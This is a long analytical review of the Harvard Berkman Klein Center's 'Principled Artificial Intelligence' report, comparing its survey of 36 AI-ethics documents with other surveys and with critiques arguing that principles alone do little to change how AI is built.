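# The Principled AI report: its reception and the debate over turning AI principles into practice

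## What the Principled AI report found and how it has been used

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* compares 36 published statements about how people ought to develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. Five researchers at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society released it in January 2020 with a large chart of the results. The lead author was Jessica Fjeld, a lecturer at Harvard Law School and assistant director of its Cyberlaw Clinic. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) sorted the contents of the documents into eight themes, such as privacy and accountability, and reported a "growing consensus" around them. They tentatively called the eight themes together the "normative core".

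The result is relevant to a long debate about whether statements of AI principles have any effect. If governments, companies and campaign groups that disagree about much else all name the same values, shared rules may be on the way, or the values may simply be easy to name. The report's usefulness in that debate depends on which documents the team chose and what it counted in them.

### Principles documents and soft law

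A principles document is a public statement in which a government, company or other body sets out how people ought to develop, use and govern AI in general. Examples include Google's 2018 AI principles and the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Most are short lists of values with a sentence or a paragraph on each. Under "transparency", for instance, a company might promise to tell people when a machine has made a decision about them.

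These documents multiplied between 2016 and 2019. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), in *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*, list events of 2016 that shaped later research and public debate. A driver died in a car running on autopilot, the first such death. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in algorithms that US law enforcement used. Misinformation spread on social media around the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. The Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies and non-profit groups, was founded the same year. By 2017 donors had raised $26 million for the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint project of Berkman Klein and the MIT Media Lab, and the Fjeld report grew out of that programme. The events help explain the mood of the period, but nobody has shown that a particular scandal led a particular company to write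 its principles.

*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, describes a problem of "principle proliferation", in which there were so many proposals that they threatened to overwhelm and confuse readers. The number kept rising. In *Ethics in Action Panel*, an account of a 2021 event at the University of Notre Dame, McAlee repeats a United Nations figure of more than 160 sets of AI principles worldwide.

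Nearly all AI principles are soft law, meaning norms that no court or regulator can enforce. Ienca and Vayena (2020), two researchers at ETH Zurich who mapped the field for the Council of Europe, classify AI principles and guidelines this way. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, is binding law, so a supervisory authority can order a company that breaches it to stop processing personal data and can fine it. A company that departs from its own AI principles may face criticism from the press or its staff, but the principles give no authority the power to punish it.

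Soft law can still come with a procedure. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working document for the experts who were about to draft a global text on AI ethics, describes how the UN agency's recommendations work. UNESCO's General Conference adopts the text, and no state has to ratify it. UNESCO then invites its member states to apply the norms through legislation or other steps, and to report on what they have done, generally every four years. A state that does nothing faces no penalty beyond the embarrassment of reporting it. If a parliament writes one of the norms into a statute, the statute binds people within that country, but the recommendation itself remains unenforceable.

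### How the team compared 36 documents

Fjeld and her co-authors used purposive sampling. They deliberately chose 36 principles documents for influence and for variety of author, place and date, and did not try to collect every one. Thirteen of the 36 came from governments, eight from companies and five from civil society groups. The other ten came from intergovernmental bodies and from coalitions with several kinds of member.

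Researchers coded the documents by hand, marking each passage that stated a principle and giving it a label. At first the list of labels grew and changed as new documents introduced new ideas. After about twenty documents, the team fixed the list at 47 principles and used it for the whole set. It then grouped the principles into eight themes by how they related to one another.

*Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* (Hilligoss, 2019) presented a draft chart in June 2019, when the set included 32 documents and the team had gathered up to 80 data points on each, including its intended audience and geographical scope. The eight themes were already in place, so they did not depend on documents added later.

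A document counted towards a theme if it contained at least one of that theme's principles. The final results were these:

| Theme | Share of documents | Principles in the theme | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% (36) | 6 | prevention of bias; inclusive design |
| Privacy | 97% (35) | 8 | consent; right to erasure |
| Accountability | 97% (35) | 10 | impact assessments; ability to appeal |
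| Transparency and explainability | 94% (34) | 8 | right to information; regular reporting |
| Safety and security | 81% (29) | 4 | predictability; security by design |
| Professional responsibility | 78% (28) | 5 | accuracy; scientific integrity |
| Human control of technology | 69% (25) | 3 | human review of decisions; ability to opt out |
| Promotion of human values | 69% (25) | 3 | access to technology; benefit to society |

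These percentages are based on only 36 documents, so each document is worth almost three percentage points, and the gap between privacy and transparency is a single document. The counting rule also favours themes with more principles, because each principle gives a document another way to qualify. Accountability has ten principles, while human control has three. The four themes with the most principles have the four highest shares, and the two with the fewest have the two lowest. Some of the ranking may therefore come from how the team drew its categories, and it would be rash to conclude that the drafters of these documents cared less about human control than about privacy.

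Under the same rule, two documents can both count towards accountability without having any specific proposal in common. One might call for impact assessments before a system is used, and the other for legal liability after it has done harm. Fjeld and colleagues knew this, and much of their text discusses the 47 principles one at a time, recording differences of interpretation as well as similarities. The eight headline figures are much easier to quote than that detail.

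Principled AI also found that the documents covering all eight themes tended to be the more recent ones. It took this as a sign of growing agreement, but only within the circles that had produced the documents. That limit is important because someone writing principles in 2019 could first read those from 2017, so some of the convergence may be borrowing.

### The human rights result

Principled AI examined the documents' treatment of human rights separately, because some used the language of ethics and others the language of international law. Twenty-three of the 36 documents (64%) referred to human rights in some way, but only five (14%) used international human rights as the framework for the whole text.

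Seven of the eight company documents referred to human rights, as did four of the five from civil society, but only six of the thirteen from governments did. One might have expected the reverse, since governments sign human rights treaties. But the numbers are small, and a reference can be a passing phrase. A company takes on no legal duty by mentioning human rights in a voluntary statement, and a government has duties under the treaties it has joined whether or not its AI strategy mentions them. Other evidence would be needed to show that companies were more committed to human rights than governments were.

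The project's earlier and final counts are also inconsistent. In June 2019 Hilligoss reported that just under half of the 32 documents referred to human rights, which is fifteen at most. Four more documents could have raised that only to nineteen, so the final figure of 23 must reflect some recoding of documents already in the set, some replacements, or both. Such changes are normal at the draft stage, but they show how far a figure of this kind depends on what the coders accept as a reference to human rights.

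### What the authors said against their own study

The Principled AI report describes its selection of documents as subjective and acknowledges that its early searches leaned towards documents from the United States and the European Union. One principle in a Japanese document fitted the report's categories badly, which illustrates, in a small way, the risk of fixing categories partway through the reading. Because the sample was not random, the percentages describe only these 36 documents and cannot be generalised to the 160 or more that others have counted.

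Fjeld came to see the lack of documents from Africa as the most important gap. In a 2021 podcast interview published by Harvard Law School, she recalled that a multilingual team with members from all over the world had found no document from the continent that met its definition, although it knew the Kenyan government was working on one. She thought this mattered because many of the people likely to feel AI's effects most had no part in writing the principles. In her account, AI is mainly a tool for efficiency. A program that replaces a caseworker in social services can handle far more cases in a day, and governments and companies look for such savings first in services for marginalised people. She argued that if everyone treated the eight themes as the end of the creative work on AI governance, the result would fall badly short. Since publication, her work has concentrated on bringing marginalised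 people into the discussion.

The other limit is on what principles themselves can achieve. Principled AI describes them as "a starting place for governance, not an end", and says that a set of principles on its own is unlikely to be "more than gently persuasive". Its effect would depend on the laws, policies, professional practices and everyday routines around it. Critics have since made the same point much more forcefully.

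### Reception

Fjeld explained the reason for the study in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). She said that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set of AI principles every other day, and was collecting them "in a clutter of open browser tabs and printouts." The vocabulary recurred, but she could not tell how similar the documents were or which were outliers, and she wanted "some kind of yardstick". In an interview excerpt that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) posted the following month, she singled out the convergence on general themes as the takeaway.

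VentureBeat, a technology news site, devoted an edition of its AI Weekly newsletter to the report, under a headline about AI principles emphasising human rights. Its writer, Seth Colaner, found the private-sector figure encouraging because it suggested that companies were looking beyond profit, "at least on paper", and thought the government figure showed that advocates had work left to do. The headline somewhat overstated the result, since 23 of the 36 documents referred to human rights and only five of those built on them. Colaner also quoted the authors' warning that principles are a starting place.

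On 31 March 2020 Fjeld discussed AI principles with Ryan Budish, a colleague at Berkman Klein who had sat on the expert group behind the OECD's principles. The Berkman Klein Center's *In Principle and In Practice* (2020), an April notice of the event, says the conversation looked at AI principles "from the macro- and micro-levels". Fjeld had compared many documents from the outside, and Budish had helped to write one. The OECD principles were among the 36 documents in the report's sample, so people at the same centre were both surveying the field and adding to it.

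On 23 July 2026, the report's page on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, showed 30,991 downloads, 76,291 abstract views and a rank of 199. That averages roughly 400 downloads a month since the paper was posted in February 2020. The total excludes copies downloaded from Harvard's own repository, and it does not show how many downloads are recent or what people did with the file. This running total is the only evidence of use on hand for 2025 and 2026, and it indicates interest in the report rather than influence.

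### Who has used it, and for what

The simplest use of the report is as evidence that AI principles had multiplied. An article proposing "actionable principles" for AI cites it in the opening lines to support the statement that recent years had seen a "veritable surge" of ethics principles. The article cites five other works for the same statement, including the surveys by Jobin and colleagues and by Hagendorff. A citation like this shows that the report had become a standard reference, but it does not rely on the report's eight themes or percentages.

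Etulain and colleagues reviewed the programme behind the report for its funders, drawing on more than 200 documents and 30 interviews. They counted over 250 publications across the whole Initiative, with academic citations that ranged "from zero to thousands", but their executive summary does not say where in that range the Fjeld report falls. The public-sector policy changes that the summary credits to grantees, such as a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts, were all local and all in the United States. It ties none of them to a survey of principles, so it gives no evidence that the report changed policy.

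UNESCO's working document of April 2020 was written for experts who were about to draft an international text. An annex of material for them to consider listed the Principled AI report first among 23 items under "Other sources". Most of the other items were the principles of individual companies and groups, including Google, IBM and Samsung. In the main text, UNESCO's staff wrote of an "emerging convergence" on certain principles, but they credited their lists to two other bodies, a UN roundtable that had settled on fifteen principles and UNESCO's own commission on the ethics of science. They cited Jobin and colleagues in a footnote on the regions missing from the debate, and adapted a set of questions from the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, a critic of relying on principles alone.

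Yet the paragraph on privacy follows the report's definition of that theme almost word for word. Both texts cover the use of data in developing AI systems and giving affected people "agency over their data and decisions made with it". The paragraph does not cite the report, but whoever prepared the working document had very probably read the Fjeld report closely enough to reuse a sentence. This modest use does not establish that the report shaped the Recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021.

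The fullest borrowing is in UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children*, a September 2020 draft for governments and businesses. Its introduction lists core themes on which AI principles converge. They are seven of the Fjeld report's eight themes, from privacy to professional responsibility, under the same names and in the same order as in that report's abstract. Only the promotion of human values is missing. Two people from Berkman Klein sat on the guidance's expert advisory board, and Budish was among those who commented on the draft. UNICEF has since revised the guidance, first in 2021 and then again, so this comparison applies only to the first version.

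UNICEF did not want to write yet another set of AI principles. It used the list as a summary of the existing ones and focused on what children in particular need, such as protection for those too young to understand what privacy is. Fjeld and colleagues had hoped for this kind of use when they wrote that policymakers could build on existing efforts.

But UNICEF stated the findings more strongly than the report did. It described the promotion of human rights as "central to most" AI principles documents. Most of the 36 documents in Principled AI's sample mentioned human rights, but only five used them as a framework. UNICEF also wrote of a "growing consensus around what the principles require", whereas Principled AI counted how many documents named each principle and recorded how differently they interpreted it.

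## Whether surveys of AI principles show real agreement

Two other surveys of AI principles appeared within a year of the Fjeld report and found much the same leading values. This is the best argument that the agreement is real. If three teams chose and sorted their documents differently and still arrived at the same short list, the list is unlikely to be the result of one team's method.

### Three surveys and one short list

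Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tried to find every AI ethics guideline they could through a scoping review, a search that follows a set protocol to map a whole body of literature. They started with four web pages that collect links to such documents, then screened the first 200 Google results for each of six search phrases and followed up the references in every eligible document. This left 84 documents, in which they identified eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. Justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half, but no principle appeared in all 84.

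In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Tübingen picked 22 major guidelines and checked them for 22 issues, a method he called "semi-systematic". Privacy and fairness appeared most often, in 18 guidelines each. Accountability appeared in 17, and transparency, safety and the common good in 16 each.

| | Fjeld and colleagues | Jobin and colleagues | Hagendorff |
|---|---|---|---|
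| Sample | 36 documents | 84 documents | 22 documents |
| Selection rule | Deliberate choice for influence and variety | Every eligible document that a set search protocol turned up | Major general guidelines up to five years old; few national or company texts |
| Languages | English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish | English, German, French, Italian, Greek | English |
| Categories | 47 principles in 8 themes | 11 principles | 22 issues |
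| What counts as coverage | At least one principle from the theme | Any passage that the coders assigned to the principle | A paragraph or more, except in very short guidelines |
| Fairness or justice | 100% | 81% | 82% |
| Privacy | 97% | 56% | 82% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 97% | 71% | 77% |
| Transparency | 94% | 87% | 73% |
| Safety or non-maleficence | 81% | 71% | 73% |

The same five values lead in all three columns, although in Hagendorff's the common good ties with two of them.

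But the results are less independent than they look, because 18 of Hagendorff's 22 guidelines are also on Jobin and colleagues' list, including Google's principles and the Montréal Declaration, a Canadian university's code. It is reassuring that separate readers found the same values in the same texts, but this is little extra evidence of how widely people hold those values. The documents' writers had evidently read one another's work too, since Jobin and colleagues found 17 of their 84 documents only by following references in ones they already had.

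Borrowing also happens between countries. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a study of papers by Chinese scholars, found 110 that discussed ethics guidelines. More than half of these referred to European texts such as the General Data Protection Regulation, while 28 referred to Chinese government guidelines. The papers show one way European wording could reach a Chinese text, although they are academic papers and not principles documents.

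### Why the privacy figures differ

The surveys in the table differ most on privacy, which appears in nearly all the documents in one survey and just over half in another. The reasons for this gap show how much the percentages depend on each survey's method.

One reason the privacy figures differ is that the two teams classified consent differently. Fjeld and colleagues counted a document under privacy if it asked for people's consent to the use of their data. Jobin and colleagues put consent under freedom and autonomy, along with choice, self-determination and empowerment. A document that called for consent but had nothing else on personal data would count toward privacy in the Fjeld survey but not in the Jobin survey.

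It is hard to tell how often this happened. Jobin's team found freedom and autonomy in 34 documents and privacy in 47. If no document were in both groups, merging the groups would give 81 of 84 documents, or 96%, almost exactly the Fjeld figure. That is an upper limit, and surely far too high, because consent is only one of seven terms in the freedom group and some documents cover both subjects. Google's principles, for instance, appear in the team's discussion of each.

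The results also depend on how strictly researchers count issues. Hagendorff generally counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in one or more paragraphs, but he made an exception for guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. His sample ranges from a 75-word list by Microsoft to a text of more than 108,000 words from the engineers' association IEEE, so a single word can count in one document while a passing remark in another does not. Overall, a stricter rule should still lower the count, so strictness cannot explain why his figure for privacy is well above Jobin's.

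The choice of documents can probably explain why the surveys found different amounts of agreement. Hagendorff generally left out texts on a single aspect of AI ethics. Jobin and colleagues included them, and their 84 documents include a German government report on automated driving and a paper on AI and gender inclusion. People writing on a narrow subject have less reason to mention every value.

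A later and larger review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), covered 200 documents and, like the Fjeld report, treated consent as part of privacy. It collected 137 descriptions of privacy, so 69% of the documents mention privacy if each description comes from a different one. A broad sample like Jobin's, combined with a broad definition like Fjeld's, therefore gives a result closer to Jobin's. This suggests that the gap comes mostly from which documents the teams read and less from how they classified consent. The comparison is loose, since the 200 documents also cover neighbouring fields such as robotics and data science.

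Broad categories can also hide thin coverage. Fjeld and colleagues found professional responsibility in 78% of their documents, but they found two of that theme's five principles, accuracy and scientific integrity, in only 19% and 6%. Of the 28 documents counted under the theme, at most nine deal with either principle, so at least 19 were counted for other reasons. The 78% figure therefore does not mean that most AI principles documents call for accurate systems.

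Sustainability is a similar case. Hagendorff grouped it with the common good and well-being, and that category appears in 73% of the guidelines he reviewed. Jobin and colleagues counted sustainability separately and found it in 14 of 84 documents, or 17%.

### Same words, different requirements

Even perfect counts would show only how many documents mention a value. Hardly anyone publishes a document against fairness, so disagreement about fairness will appear in the details, which percentages don't measure. Jobin's team also read the details and found that the documents diverged on what each principle means, why it matters, whom it applies to and how to put it into practice.

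Transparency is the most common principle in their survey. Most of the documents present it as a way to reduce harm, but some justify it on legal grounds and others as a way to win trust. They also differ on what a developer should disclose, with proposals including source code, the use of data, the limits of a system and the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit groups mainly propose audits, whereas companies mostly suggest technical solutions. This difference matters because an independent auditor can look for things a company would rather not show, while a technical tool may leave the company in charge of what people see.

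The 71% of documents counted as including responsibility contradict one another about who bears it. They variously assign it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. At least one says AI itself should be held accountable in a human-like way, while several others say only humans can be ultimately responsible.

Corrêa and colleagues found a comparable split over fairness. A policy paper by the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, connects fairness with AI that provides "socio-economic opportunities for all". A set of principles from New Zealand defines fairness as AI systems not unjustly harming people. A company whose product harmed nobody but helped only the rich would meet the New Zealand definition without providing opportunities for all.

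Principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues note that developers may need larger and more varied datasets to remove bias from AI systems, but that respecting privacy and autonomy means giving people more control over their data, which some will want to withhold. Two organisations could endorse both fairness and privacy, rank them differently and build quite different systems. The team found no clear guidance in the documents on which principle should come first or how to settle such conflicts.

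The shared list still has some use. It gives a legislator a fair idea of the subjects people expect a law to cover, but little idea of what the law should require. And a company that has published a privacy principle has conceded that others may reasonably ask how it handles data.

### What the documents leave out

AI guidelines can also resemble each other in what they omit. Hagendorff found that only two of 22 guidelines dealt with the hidden burdens of AI, such as its energy use and the low-paid work of labelling data and moderating content. Hardly any covered political abuse through automated propaganda, deepfakes or election fraud. Only the Montréal Declaration and a 2019 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group, explicitly addressed democratic control of AI systems. None discussed industry funding of university research.

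Hagendorff noticed that the most common values were those for which engineers had developed technical fixes, or could do so. Technology companies already offered software for detecting bias, and researchers had worked out privacy-preserving ways to use data. Other problems, such as low wages for data labelling, cannot be fixed with software. This suggests a less flattering explanation of the convergence, that drafters settled on the problems their own profession knew how to handle. Hagendorff's counts fit that explanation but do not establish it, because engineers may equally have built the tools in response to existing demand for fairness and privacy.

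He acknowledged that his list of omissions also depends on his own choices. He had excluded guidelines on robots, which helps explain why robot ethics was missing. He thought it was justifiable for guidelines to omit artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, because the technology was "purely speculative", though few people in the field would say so without qualification in 2026.

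The main gaps also appeared in the larger sample. Labour rights, sustainability and truthfulness were among the least mentioned principles in the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues read.

### Is there a core to find?

In *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles* (2021), Ravit Dotan, then a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, drew a more sceptical conclusion from the surveys. She compared five overviews: the three in the table, the five-principle framework from the *Harvard Data Science Review*, and a keyword study of 27 documents by Yi Zeng and colleagues. Each produced a different set of themes. Dotan pointed out that extracting a core from the five sets would again require choosing which overviews to include, what method to use and how to apply it. Different choices would give different cores, so she thought a unique set unlikely.

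She then supposed that someone did find a common core. Like Fjeld, she worried about who had been left out of writing the documents. If everyone adopted the common core, large populations would have to live under principles that a small elite had drawn up, and existing imbalances of power would get worse.

Her argument about uniqueness proves less than it may seem to. Five lists can differ on peripheral themes and still share the central ones, which is roughly what the table shows. The differences do rule out treating one team's number of themes, whether five, eight or eleven, as a discovery about ethics. Her argument about power is stronger and does not depend on the first. The problem it raises gets worse as the convergence becomes more solid, because close agreement among a narrow group of authors is easy to mistake for agreement among everybody.

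Institutions seem to stress what suits them. Dotan reports that Zeng's team found companies mentioned privacy and security much less than other bodies did, and governments mentioned accountability less. She suggests that companies and governments may find these subjects sensitive. The Fjeld figures show almost no sign of this pattern because they do not measure emphasis. In the larger review by Corrêa and colleagues, the main concern was transparency for governments (89.5% of their documents), reliability for companies (87.5%) and fairness for civil society groups (88.2%).

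### Larger samples and newer surveys

Corrêa and colleagues wanted to correct the earlier surveys. They objected to choosing documents by popularity and complained that none of the three teams had released its data in a form that let others replicate the findings. Their team, based mainly in Brazil, merged two public collections, searched the web for more documents, and published the full dataset. The 200 documents came from 37 countries, in five languages, and the team sorted their contents into 17 principles. The top five were again transparency, fairness, privacy, accountability, and a combined category of reliability and safety.

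This is useful support for the short list, but it is not entirely independent of the earlier surveys. The team took its starting list of principles from them and expanded it later, and coders who begin with a list tend to find what is on it.

The larger sample still included only one document from Africa, seven from Latin America and one from India. The researchers attributed this partly to the languages and search methods they used. They also noted that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy. A survey of guidelines will overlook countries that address the subject by statute, so a lack of documents from a region may reflect the type of document surveyed more than an absence of norms. The ranking of principles also varied among regions with many documents. In Asia, doing good and avoiding harm ranked fifth, and accountability dropped to sixth.

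More recent work has not settled on a common set of categories. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists one later survey that started from four principles and another that found 22. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares AI guidelines with model cards, the information sheets that developers publish about their models. It sorts the requirements under reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence, with no separate heading for privacy or fairness.

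*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares documents from the European Union, the United States, China and the IEEE, and again finds that privacy and transparency are the most emphasised principles. Between 2018 and 2023, mentions of privacy rose by 37% and mentions of fairness by 45%. These increases are a sign of growing attention, but a count of mentions cannot show whether the EU and China mean the same thing by privacy. One limitation the study lists is that such diverse documents are difficult to code in a standard way.

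Researchers have started to use surveys of AI principles as standards for how generative AI should behave, a use that the surveys' designers may not have intended. *Ethics Testing* (2026) proposes systematic tests for the harms of generative systems, which require a definition of ethics to test against. It adopts the 17 principles that Corrêa and colleagues identified in organisations' guidelines, on the grounds that they cover the existing guidelines comprehensively.

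The survey's counts are an awkward guide to testing chatbots, because nearly two-thirds of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use. Truthfulness, the principle that AI systems must provide truthful information, was among the least mentioned of the 17 principles. Corrêa and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the growth of generative AI had made it more urgent and left much of the guidelines' discussion outdated. A tester who ranked the principles by how often the documents mention them would put truthfulness near the bottom, even though millions of people use chatbots to look things up.

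## The case that principles are not enough, and the replies

Surveys can show which values AI principles name, but they don't measure whether the principles change how anyone builds software. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethics researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that there was little reason to expect such a change. The institute announced the article on 4 November 2019 in a press release, *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019). He was not replying to the final Fjeld report, which came out two months later. His evidence that AI principles were converging included the survey of 84 documents by Jobin and colleagues.

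### What medicine has and AI development lacks

The argument rests on a comparison with medicine, because many AI principles resemble medical ones. Medical ethicists often use principlism, which means reasoning from four principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI proposed a similar set: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. None of the four medical principles settles a hard case by itself. If a patient refuses a transfusion that would save her life, beneficence is a reason to give it and autonomy is a reason to respect her refusal. The doctor has to work out what each principle requires in this situation, which ethicists call specification, and then how much weight each deserves.

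The resemblance gives AI principles some of medicine's credibility. Mittelstadt doubted that they deserved it, because AI development lacks four things that support medical principles.

Medicine has a shared aim that AI development lacks. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they are broadly on the patient's side, and the law supports this with fiduciary duties, which are duties to put another person's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. A firm that builds software to score insurance applicants owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with the applicants'. Hospitals have budgets too, and private companies develop many new therapies, but strict regulation limits how far either can sacrifice patients to profit. People affected by AI mostly have to rely on individual developers' consciences or on companies' fear of bad publicity,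 which lasts only as long as the public pays attention.

Medicine also has a long history of failing badly and then revising its norms. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, from 1847, was paternalistic and barely addressed what patients wanted. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and new American research rules followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The association's current code gives detailed guidance on particular practices. The codes of the IEEE and of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), another large professional body for computing, are short and theoretical by comparison. Programmers would find it hard to develop norms this detailed, because they may never learn whom their system has harmed, and a large project may have no one who understands all of it.

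Hospitals turn principles into practice through ethics committees, written policies and precedents, so doctors rarely have to reason directly from a principle such as "justice". AI researchers had developed methods such as Value-Sensitive Design, which brings values and affected people into the design process, but had mostly tried them in universities. These methods are also poor at showing how far the finished product respects a given value. They cost money, and a company in a hurry may drop them.

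Finally, a negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit. Most countries let anyone write software without a licence, so the ACM can do no more than expel a member who breaks its code, and that person can keep working. Data protection law covers some harms, but Mittelstadt found nothing in AI comparable to medicine's system of boards, committees and courts.

### From an agreed principle to a disputed rule

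Even if AI had all of medicine's institutions, its developers would still have to decide what their principles mean. Fairness, for example, is what philosophers call an essentially contested concept. Reasonable people disagree about what it means because their wider moral and political views differ.

Suppose a bank uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. The software flags 40 people in group A, 30 of them correctly, and 16 in group B, 12 of them correctly. In both groups, 75% of the flags are correct and the software catches 60% of the people who would default. But it also wrongly flags ten of the 50 reliable borrowers in group A (20%), compared with four of the 80 in group B (5%). Someone could reasonably call the software fair because of the first two percentages, or unfair because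 of the third. As long as the groups default at different rates and the software flags some people wrongly, no useful version of it can make all three percentages the same for both groups.

Everyone at the bank can endorse fairness without agreeing on which percentages to equalise. Mittelstadt described moving from general principles through mid-level norms to concrete requirements, with a moral choice at every stage. People who agreed on fairness never agreed to those choices, so their consensus does not justify the final requirement. Each choice needs its own defence, and a developer who equalises wrongful flags cannot defend that decision by citing the number of documents that favour fairness, whether it is 84 or 8,400.

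Mittelstadt made five recommendations:

- Anyone who launches a set of principles should explain how it will have an effect, with binding accountability, documentation of models and data, and independent audits.
- Companies should give researchers access to real commercial systems, so that norms can grow out of actual cases.
- Governments may need to license the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police.
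- AI ethics should examine companies and their business models as well as the conduct of individual developers.
- People should treat ethics as a continuing process of argument, and stop expecting a technical fix to end it.

He also said one could call the principled approach successful if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and data subjects (the people whose data a system processes). A law that only required companies to assess risks and keep records would not meet this standard, and even a law with the right duties would meet it only if the law had come out of AI ethics.

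### Do guidelines change decisions?

In his study of 22 guidelines, Hagendorff asked whether they affect practice, and his short answer was "No, most often not." Companies want to release products quickly, few of them give engineers the authority to raise ethical concerns, and nothing happens to anyone who ignores a guideline. He allowed for exceptions, such as Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a US military project, after its employees protested. Even there, he suspected that Google was worried about its reputation as well as ethics.

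Hagendorff also argued that guidelines can do harm by suggesting to legislators that industry can govern itself without binding law. Events in Brussels lend this some support. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that industry representatives on the European Commission's 52-member expert group had got the group's non-negotiable ethical principles deleted. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained afterwards that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". Haggstrom (2019) quoted the remark with approval, but he had helped Metzinger draft text that the group did not use, so both men had reason to be disappointed.

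The episode shows that industry weakened a voluntary text, but not that guidelines delayed a law. Showing delay would require knowing what legislators would have done without the guidelines. Ten of the 22 guidelines in Hagendorff's own table discuss legislation or the legal status of AI, which is odd if their purpose was to prevent legislation, and the European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024. Guidelines may still have slowed or weakened the Act, but the evidence for this is weak.

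The effect of a code on individual decisions is easier to test. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. They told about half that the ACM's code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, most adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted online, and either chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

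The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario, among either students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner when it detected an official test. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 43% were willing to write such software, compared with 38% of those who had not.

This counts against the view that reading a code is enough, but the samples were small, and the study could have missed a modest effect. In the scenario on collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the two options, compared with 46% of those who hadn't. The students differed in the same direction (52% against 35%). With 11 scenarios, a gap like this could easily be chance, but a larger study might find otherwise. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical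 standards, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to a general ethical message. Participants said what they would do at an imaginary firm, with no real boss or deadline and no penalty for breaking the code.

Critics of AI principles have drawn stronger conclusions from the experiment than it supports. Hagendorff concluded that codes do not change the behaviour of technology professionals. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, wrote that developers "did not alter their established ways of working", although the researchers had not observed any developers at work. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, was more careful, telling his university's news service that the team had been "unable to find any effect" (NC State, 2018).

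A side result of the experiment may be more useful. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so knowing about the scandal may not explain the difference. Still, the result fits Mittelstadt's account of medicine, where the memory of disasters did much to shape the norms.

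Research on codes outside computing is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt relied on *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño that pooled results from more than 30 years of research into unethical decisions at work. Mittelstadt reports that the mere existence of a code has no detectable effect, and that codes make a difference only where organisations enforce them and build them into their culture.

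A University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, was more favourable to codes. Its meta-analysis found that codes had a significant positive effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management. The two analyses conflict over whether a code alone has any effect, but both support enforcement. Some of the conflict may come from treating all codes alike. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, proposed that a code's impact depends on five factors besides its existence, including its content. All this research also applies only indirectly to AI principles, since an employer's code of conduct is much closer to an employee's daily work than a government's statement about AI is.

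Interviews with AI developers provide more direct evidence. Munn cites a study in which Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies involved in AI development. All the interviewees thought ethics was important, but all said no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. The sample is small, and the answers are better evidence that companies neglect ethics than that principles fail, because a company may never have adopted any principles.

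### The harsher view and the defence of guidelines

Munn thinks AI principles are useless. Their key terms are so vague that even the oil and gas industry presents its use of AI as a contribution to sustainability. In his view, the AI industry and university courses also largely ignore ethics, and nothing enforces the principles. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave it no power to stop any of them. O’Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, similarly complains that there is no legal requirement to be ethical. That is true of ethics in general, although the law already requires some of what AI principles include, such as data protection.

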